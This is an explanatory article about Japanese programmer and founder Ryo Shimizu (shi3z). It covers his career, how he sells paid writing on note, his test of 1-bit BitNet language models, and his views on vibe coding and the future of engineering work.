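# Ryo Shimizu's paid writing on generative AI

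## Who Ryo Shimizu is and how his paid writing is sold

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, born 1976) is a Japanese programmer, company founder and author who writes for readers in Japan about generative AI, which produces text, images and code. He goes by shi3z online. He keeps a free blog, "shi3z's diary", has written books on programming and AI, and publishes on note, a Japanese site where writers can post articles for free or sell them.

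### From UEI to Ghelia

Shimizu comes from Nagaoka, in Niigata Prefecture, and entered university in 1994. As a student at the University of Electro-Communications, he helped develop the operating system for a Microsoft game console, according to *Shimizu Ryō*, his author profile at the magazine Nippon.com. In 1998 he joined Dwango, a Japanese internet company, and was vice president of its North American arm until 2003, when he founded UEI (short for Ubiquitous Entertainment). During his UEI years, the technology site TechWave introduced him on its podcast as a "genius programmer/super creator", an official distinction that Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency awards.

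He ran UEI for about 14 years, and its business came to include deep learning software, which uses many-layered neural networks to learn from data. He gives the fullest account of how that period ended in an interview with 鷲尾 (Washio), *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る* ("We will build the age in which every industry turns to AI"). The interview was published by Globis Capital Partners, a venture capital firm that invested in his next company, so the setting is friendly, but Shimizu is frank about his limits as a manager. He says he had never learned management in a large organisation and had run UEI on instinct. By the time the company had around 130 people, with more than 20 reporting directly to him, he had concluded that he could not manage a group larger than 20.

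Around then he decided to build something because he wanted to, though he also hoped it might bring in contract work. The result was the enchantMOON, a tablet designed around handwriting. Several companies got in touch after seeing it, including Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), Sony's research company.

The two firms began the joint Delta Project in 2014. According to Sony CSL's *Spin Out from Cybernetic Intelligence*, the project developed AI for processing handwriting, recognising images and searching technical documents. Sony put in little money at first. Shimizu told Washio that he asked for at least a hundred times the budget for the following year and got it, which persuaded him that he could trust his partners. In June 2017 Sony CSL, UEI and the investment firm WiL set up Ghelia, a joint venture based on this technology, with Shimizu as president and chief executive.

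The change of scale reduced his control somewhat. He had made every final decision himself at UEI, but he said the things he had to do fell by about 90 per cent at Ghelia. His deputy, Makoto Saitō, who had come from Sony, recalled having to explain repeatedly that even Shimizu could not give orders outside his own area.

Ghelia built AI systems for other companies. One client was Try Group, a tutoring business that had relied on long tests and each classroom's teachers to find pupils' weak points. Ghelia and Try replaced this with a test of about ten minutes. An AI system used the results to work out which subjects and units a pupil should study. Try did not have enough data at the start, so tens of thousands of pupils first took a test that Try had written to collect it. A second system picked out practice problems to suit the pupil's weaknesses and the university the pupil hoped to enter.

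Shimizu thought AI could do much more than a tutoring product would suggest. He told Washio that people at AI conferences were most surprised by a machine winning at Go, more so than by one telling dogs from cats in pictures. To win, a program has to analyse a position, judge it and form a strategy. He reasoned from this that AI could also make management decisions from a company's accounts, and with enough data could make them more accurately than people. That is a large step, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a company's accounts provide neither. Shimizu was also selling AI to businesses at the time, and he cited no trial comparing such a system with human managers.

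That conversation took place after Ghelia had raised money from Globis in April 2020 and from four more investors, including the Norinchukin Bank, that October. A more recent interview, DeveloperZine's *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質*, from the second half of 2026, is about generative AI itself. It introduces Shimizu as Ghelia's founder and covers vibe coding, which means making software by telling an AI what you want and writing little or no code by hand. The headline gives his view of what engineers need, roughly "general education is the art of using fewer tokens". Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

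### The books

Education and programming were already together in the title of one of his books. Washio's interview names three, each from a different publisher:

- *増補版 教養としてのプログラミング講座* ("A Course in Programming as General Education", enlarged edition), from Chuokoron-Shinsha
- *よくわかる人工知能* ("Understanding AI"), from Kadokawa
- *プログラミングバカ一代* (roughly "The Life of a Programming Fool"), from Shobunsha

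Only the second is explicitly about AI. It also appears in the *Shimizu Ryō* profile, which still lists him as head of UEI, so the book very probably dates from the deep learning boom of the 2010s, before chatbots made generative AI widely known. A reader who buys it for advice on today's language models is likely to be disappointed.

For articles in outside publications, the publication deals with the reader, and any fee is between the editor and Shimizu. Nippon.com, for example, lists an article by him dated April 12, 2017.

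### How note sells writing

On note, writers sell directly to readers and set their own prices. The basic unit is the paid article, which a reader must buy to see in full. It often begins with a free opening that is long enough to show the subject and style. Because the opening is chosen to help sell the article, it may not be typical of the rest.

Writers on note can also group articles into collections called magazines. Some magazines are free, while others require a one-time payment or a subscription. A single article suits a reader with one problem to solve. Subscribers pay for articles the author has not yet written, so how often the author posts matters as much as the price.

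To buy an article on note, a reader registers a credit card and then makes the purchase, according to gihyo.jp's beginner's guide to the site. Since January 17, 2025, readers using a web browser have also been able to pay more quickly through Amazon Pay, using the card details already in their Amazon account (note, 2025). A reader can buy a single article without joining note, but must join to buy a paid magazine.

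Writers can also receive money in other ways. Readers can send support to an author they like, which is more like a tip than a purchase because it doesn't depend on a locked text. note's description of its app also mentions memberships, which connect people who share an interest.

Transactions on note totalled 17 billion yen in the financial year to November 2024, according to the company, which also said that more than 155,000 people had earned money on the site since it began. Because the two figures cover different periods, dividing one by the other would not give a typical income. The 17 billion yen is also turnover before fees, so writers did not receive all of it.

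Shimizu's place in this market is much less clear. Neither Washio's interview nor the Nippon.com profile mentions his note account, so neither gives a price, a number of paid articles or a magazine from which to estimate what a regular reader would spend. Neither gives a reason for charging readers. The closest Shimizu comes is telling Washio that Ghelia was considering two sorts of consumer product, a free service that anyone could use, like Google, and an expensive one for a narrower group who would get a great deal out of it, like Photoshop. He was talking about applications and did not extend the idea to his free diary and paid articles.

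## What the articles teach and argue

Shimizu tries out new AI methods himself and shares the results with other programmers. For example, his early 2024 article *驚異の1ビットLLMを試す。果たして本当に学習できるのか?* ("Trying the amazing 1-bit LLM: can it really learn?") is about a proposal from Microsoft researchers to shrink large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, to about a tenth of their usual size.

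The blogger kaeken (2024) linked to the article on March 6, 2024, in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs by Microsoft まとめ*. The link text ends with a vertical bar and the name shi3z, the format note uses for page titles, so Shimizu very probably published the article on note. kaeken did not say whether it was free or paid.

A link next to it leads to BitNetWikipedia110M, a model in Shimizu's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Judging by its name, it is a small model with 110 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. According to kaeken, Microsoft had not yet released its own model, so anyone who wanted to test the idea had to train one.

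kaeken also summarised the claims then going around, under the headline "1ビットLLMの衝撃" ("The impact of the 1-bit LLM"), without naming an author. The claims may not be Shimizu's, but they give an idea of what Japanese programmers were hearing when he ran his test.

### How a 1-bit model works

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results. Each weight usually takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB, too much for a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory.

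In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues limited each weight to -1, 0 or 1. They named their design BitNet b1.58 because three values need log₂(3), or about 1.58, bits. "1-bit" is a loose name, since one bit can distinguish only two values.

A computer cannot store a single weight in 1.58 bits, but it can pack five weights into one byte. Five weights with three possible values each have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations, and a byte can represent 256. That is 1.6 bits per weight, so 70 billion weights take up 14 GB. The real total would be somewhat higher, because such models usually keep a few parts at higher precision and the computer also needs working memory.

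The arithmetic gets simpler too. Suppose the inputs are 2, 5 and 3, and the weights are 1, 0 and -1. The computer adds the 2, skips the 5 and subtracts the 3:

2 - 3 = -1

With ordinary weights such as 0.7, 0.1 and -0.9, it would have to do three multiplications before adding the results (1.4 + 0.5 - 2.7 = -0.8).

There is more than one way to round ordinary weights to so few values. kaeken's post includes a few lines of code that subtract the average weight and keep only the sign of what is left. This nearly always produces two values, not three, as in the original BitNet design of 2023. BitNet b1.58 divides each weight by the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, and then rounds to the nearest of -1, 0 and 1. Here is what the two methods do to four weights:

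| Original weight | 0.4 | -0.1 | 0.6 | -0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to two values | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| Rounded to three values | 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |

The weight of -0.1 hardly matters in the original. With three values it becomes 0 and that input has no effect, but with two values it counts as much as the -0.5.

kaeken wrote that engineers could already experiment with an open implementation called BitNetTransformer. If Shimizu used it for his test, and if it rounded weights as kaeken's code does, he tested the older two-value design, not the one in the news.

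### Can it really learn?

Shimizu asks a sensible question in his title. Training a neural network means making a huge number of tiny changes to its weights. If a weight can only be -1, 0 or 1, rounding erases a change of 0.001, and the model never improves.

The usual solution is to keep a high-precision copy of every weight during training. The model calculates with the rounded weights, but the training program applies each small change to the precise copy. Once enough changes have built up, the rounded weight changes too.

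趙, 田原 and colleagues point out in *確率的丸めを用いた言語モデルの量子化を意識した学習* ("Quantisation-aware training of language models using stochastic rounding") that this copy takes up memory. The saving from 140 GB to 14 GB applies to running a finished model. Training a model of that size would still require 140 GB for a 16-bit copy of the weights, plus whatever else the training program has to store. This was hardly an obstacle for Shimizu, because 110 million weights take up only 440 MB even at 32 bits each.

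The same researchers, from the University of Tokyo and Fujitsu, tried to do without the precise copy by rounding at random. If a weight is 0 and training calls for an increase of 0.1, ordinary rounding would return it to 0 every time. Their method would round it to 1 with a probability of 10 per cent and to 0 otherwise, so the average change is still 0.1. They found that language models could learn this way using only low-precision weights. This reduces the memory needed for training, but the resulting models may not be as good.

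A model as small as Shimizu's can show whether training works at all, but it is much weaker evidence for Ma and colleagues' main claim that BitNet b1.58 matches a 16-bit model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. They compared the models on practical tasks and on perplexity, a measure of the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next token. (A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.) To check the claim independently, Shimizu would have needed a 16-bit model of the same size as his own, trained on the same articles. kaeken linked to Shimizu's test without reporting the result.

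### Is addition enough?

The claim in kaeken's summary that a computer can now do all of a model's calculations with addition alone is an exaggeration. Ternary weights remove the multiplication of inputs by weights, which is most of the work when a model handles a short text. But a step called attention, which works out how the tokens in a text relate to one another, still multiplies numbers that the model has calculated from the text, and these are not limited to -1, 0 and 1. Comparing (2, 5, 3) with (1, 4, 2), for instance, takes three multiplications: 2 + 20 + 6 = 28. Other steps involve division and exponentials.

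The summary also says that BitNet runs 8.9 times faster than a conventional model with 70 billion weights. That figure is for throughput, the total amount of text a system produces in a given time. A smaller model leaves more memory free, so a company can serve more users at once on the same GPU. Someone running a single chat at home would not necessarily get answers 8.9 times faster.

A third suggestion was that AI might move from GPUs to chips designed for addition. There has been some progress towards running these models without a GPU. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *1-bit AI Infra*, introduced bitnet.cpp, software that runs BitNet b1.58 on an ordinary computer's main processor. They describe it as lossless, meaning that the software itself does not worsen the model's output. The term does not cover any loss from using three values in the first place.

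Researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University later compared a BitNet b1.58 model of about two billion weights with other small models on 16 benchmarks. BitNet averaged 54.19 per cent, just behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B at 55.23 per cent. It needed 0.4 GB of memory, compared with Qwen's 2.6 GB, and on a laptop it produced 34.5 tokens a second to Qwen's 15.4.

For someone choosing a model to run at home, though, the more relevant comparison is with an ordinary model compressed after training. A 4-bit version of the same Qwen model scored 52.15 per cent, about two points below BitNet. So the method works well at this size, but its advantage over simpler compression is modest, at least in accuracy. These scores also don't show whether a model with 70 billion weights would do as well.

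### Running larger models

Shimizu has also used hardware that few of his readers are likely to own. On Hugging Face, he reported an error when running InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M on four Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The model is open-weight, so people can download and run it themselves, and it can take in a million tokens of text at once.

The model has about seven billion weights, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits, so they would easily fit on one of his GPUs. Long texts require more memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. With a million tokens, these results can take up far more space than the weights. Shimizu's error may have had another cause, such as a software fault. But 1-bit weights would help less with long texts than the tenfold saving suggests, because they don't shrink the stored results.

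### What is left for programmers

Shimizu's most recent views come from the two-part DeveloperZine interview, which draws on a conversation with the AI publication AIdiver. DeveloperZine presents both parts as about work and skills, not AI safety or regulation.

The first part is about vibe coding. DeveloperZine dates the term to February 2025 and notes that, just over a year and a half later, AI could write a spreadsheet clone in 30 minutes. A clone is a favourable case, though, because everyone knows what a spreadsheet does and nobody has to work out the program's purpose.

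Shimizu argues that a user's general education saves tokens. His earlier book presented programming as part of general education, but he now presents general education as a tool for making software. His reasoning is probably that people who know more can ask for what they want more precisely. Someone who has studied statistics can ask for the standard deviation of a set of exam marks, while someone who hasn't may need a paragraph to describe it and several attempts to get it. AI companies commonly charge by the token, so those attempts cost money and take time.

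However, the instruction is often a small part of the bill. When an AI system builds a program, it also uses tokens to read files, write code and correct its mistakes. Shortening a request from fifty words to five saves very few tokens by comparison, so most of the benefit would have to come from preventing mistakes. AI can also fill gaps in a user's education. A person who doesn't know the term "standard deviation" can describe the idea and ask what it's called. AI can't as easily supply the knowledge to tell whether its answer makes sense, and this seems to be the better argument for education.

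In the second part, *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」* ("The engineers the AI age needs are 'people who can think of something for someone'"), Shimizu told DeveloperZine that what remains for engineers is "being human", not the ability to write code. Engineers used to spend most of their time writing programs, and now they spend more of it waiting for AI to write them. He thinks their value is moving to psychology, general education and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is looking.

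The can is an odd example for engineers, but it fits the title because a person who picks it up has noticed a problem and dealt with it without being asked. Much useful software starts similarly, when somebody sees that a task is harder for other people than it needs to be. One example is the short test for tutoring pupils from Shimizu's own company, Ghelia. The enchantMOON fits less well because he built it mainly for himself.

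The strongest reason to doubt him is that someone still has to be responsible for the code. If a payroll program written by AI underpays people or exposes their bank details, kindness will not help anyone find the fault. An engineer can use AI to look for it, but has to know what to ask and when to distrust the answer. So far, people have learned this largely by writing programs themselves. If new engineers stop doing that, they will need another way to learn it. The interview also covers how to train people, so Shimizu evidently sees this as part of the problem.

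Skilled programmers have earned good salaries partly because they were scarce. Kindness and an interest in other people are much more common, so engineers could come to depend more on these qualities and still earn less. The change might also extend beyond engineers. Shimizu had earlier told Washio that AI could make management decisions more accurately than people, and the second part of the DeveloperZine interview discusses how the work of business staff is changing.

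## How the paid writing differs from the free diary

It is unclear whether Shimizu's paid articles are longer and more detailed than his free diary posts. His 1-bit LLM test may have been free or paid, and kaeken linked to no diary post on the same subject.

A fair comparison would need three pieces on the same AI model from about the same time: a diary post, a free note article and a paid one. If both note articles had more code than the diary post, the reason would probably be the site, not the payment. Even if the paid note article had more code than the free one, payment might not be the reason, since Shimizu might charge for the subjects that need more code.

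### Two sites, two sets of readers

Writers can have reasons other than money for using note. *いいねを押そうとしたら、noteに186本引っ越すことになった* ("I tried to press 'like' and ended up moving 186 articles to note") (qzuryu, 2026) describes copying a blog to the site. qzuryu thought this was worthwhile as long as it took almost no effort, because note has readers who would rarely visit the blog.

If the same is true of Shimizu, his diary readers and his note readers need different things. Regular readers of a diary already know the author and can follow a passing remark about one of his companies. Someone who finds a note article by searching for the name of an AI model may only want to get that model running. Shimizu would then have good reason to be more personal in the diary and more practical on note, even if he charged for neither.

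It is also unclear whether the diary has continued alongside note or note has replaced it, and the dates on note are weak evidence. An ordinary new post cannot be backdated, but qzuryu found that note can import articles from another blog with their original dates. Imported articles appear at the matching place in the author's archive, not among the site's new posts.

qzuryu decided to import everything written up to April 1, 2026 this way, and to publish most of the later articles as new posts, one every day or two. The exceptions were pieces that would seem stale months later, such as one written just after a World Cup match, which would keep their original dates. So two articles that qzuryu wrote in the same week could appear months apart on note.

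If Shimizu had imported five years of diary entries in an afternoon, he would seem to have kept up both sites for five years, and some apparent pairs of posts would be the same text twice. A long gap doesn't reliably show that a writer has left either, because qzuryu's note account had been inactive since 2021.

### What a buyer might get

At least some of Shimizu's technical work, including his small 1-bit model, is available for free on Hugging Face. If he charged for the 1-bit article, buyers were probably paying for the explanation, the training code or the measurements, not the model.

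Those could still be worth paying for, because someone who wants to train a similar model on their own text needs to know how long the training took and what went wrong. People can't learn that from the finished model, which only lets them see how well it writes.

Length is a poor measure of this kind of value. Ten lines of working code can save a programmer a day, while a long essay on the future of AI may add little to what Shimizu has said in interviews. But code goes out of date faster than an essay, and a script from early 2024 may no longer run because the software it depends on has changed. It therefore helps buyers to check when Shimizu last updated an article.

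Some writers on note put a price on an article but leave the whole text open and invite readers to pay if they liked it. Anyone can read such an article for free, just like a diary post.

Ma and colleagues released their paper on BitNet b1.58 on February 27, 2024, and kaeken linked to Shimizu's article eight days later. If Shimizu was responding to that paper, he trained a model and wrote about it in at most eight days. That speed is useful to readers who want to know quickly whether an idea works, but it leaves little time for careful comparisons with other models.

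### Who reads him

The title of the 1-bit article assumes some knowledge. It uses "LLM" without explaining it, and whether a 1-bit model can learn is only interesting to readers who see why it might not. Shimizu's book "Understanding AI" has a title for beginners, so he doesn't write only for specialists.

kaeken is the clearest example of a reader from the first group. The post gives points about BitNet in English, each followed by a Japanese version, and compares the design with Meta's LLaMA models on performance, memory use and delay. Shimizu's article and model come under the heading "verification". kaeken evidently saw him as someone who tests a claim, where others only pass it on. This is a good sign of his standing with one technically minded blogger, but most readers never write about what they read, and those who do may know more than the rest.

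DeveloperZine aims at a similar but broader group. It describes itself as supporting engineers' decisions about technology and organisations, and it introduces Shimizu as both an engineer and a manager. The second part of its interview also discusses business staff, which suggests that an editor there thought his views would interest people who run teams as well as those who write code. These readers may not be the same people who buy his articles, since an interview about careers and a guide to running a model meet different needs.

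Likes on note are an imperfect measure of how much readers value an article. When qzuryu tried to like an acquaintance's article, the site asked for a login, but qzuryu had forgotten both the password and the email address. Many readers would give up at that point. Buyers don't need an account, so some people who paid for an article may be unable to like it. Other readers may like an article after reading only its free opening.

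Comments have a similar weakness, because people who are stuck or annoyed have more reason to write than those whose code ran the first time. Sales would be better evidence of demand, but buyers decide from the title and opening, so sales don't show whether the rest was good.

Kaeken's list of links and DeveloperZine's introductions to the interview contain no criticism of Shimizu's accuracy or tone. That is weak evidence in his favour, since few people would criticise him in either place. A report from a programmer who had repeated one of his tests, saying whether the results matched, would be more useful.
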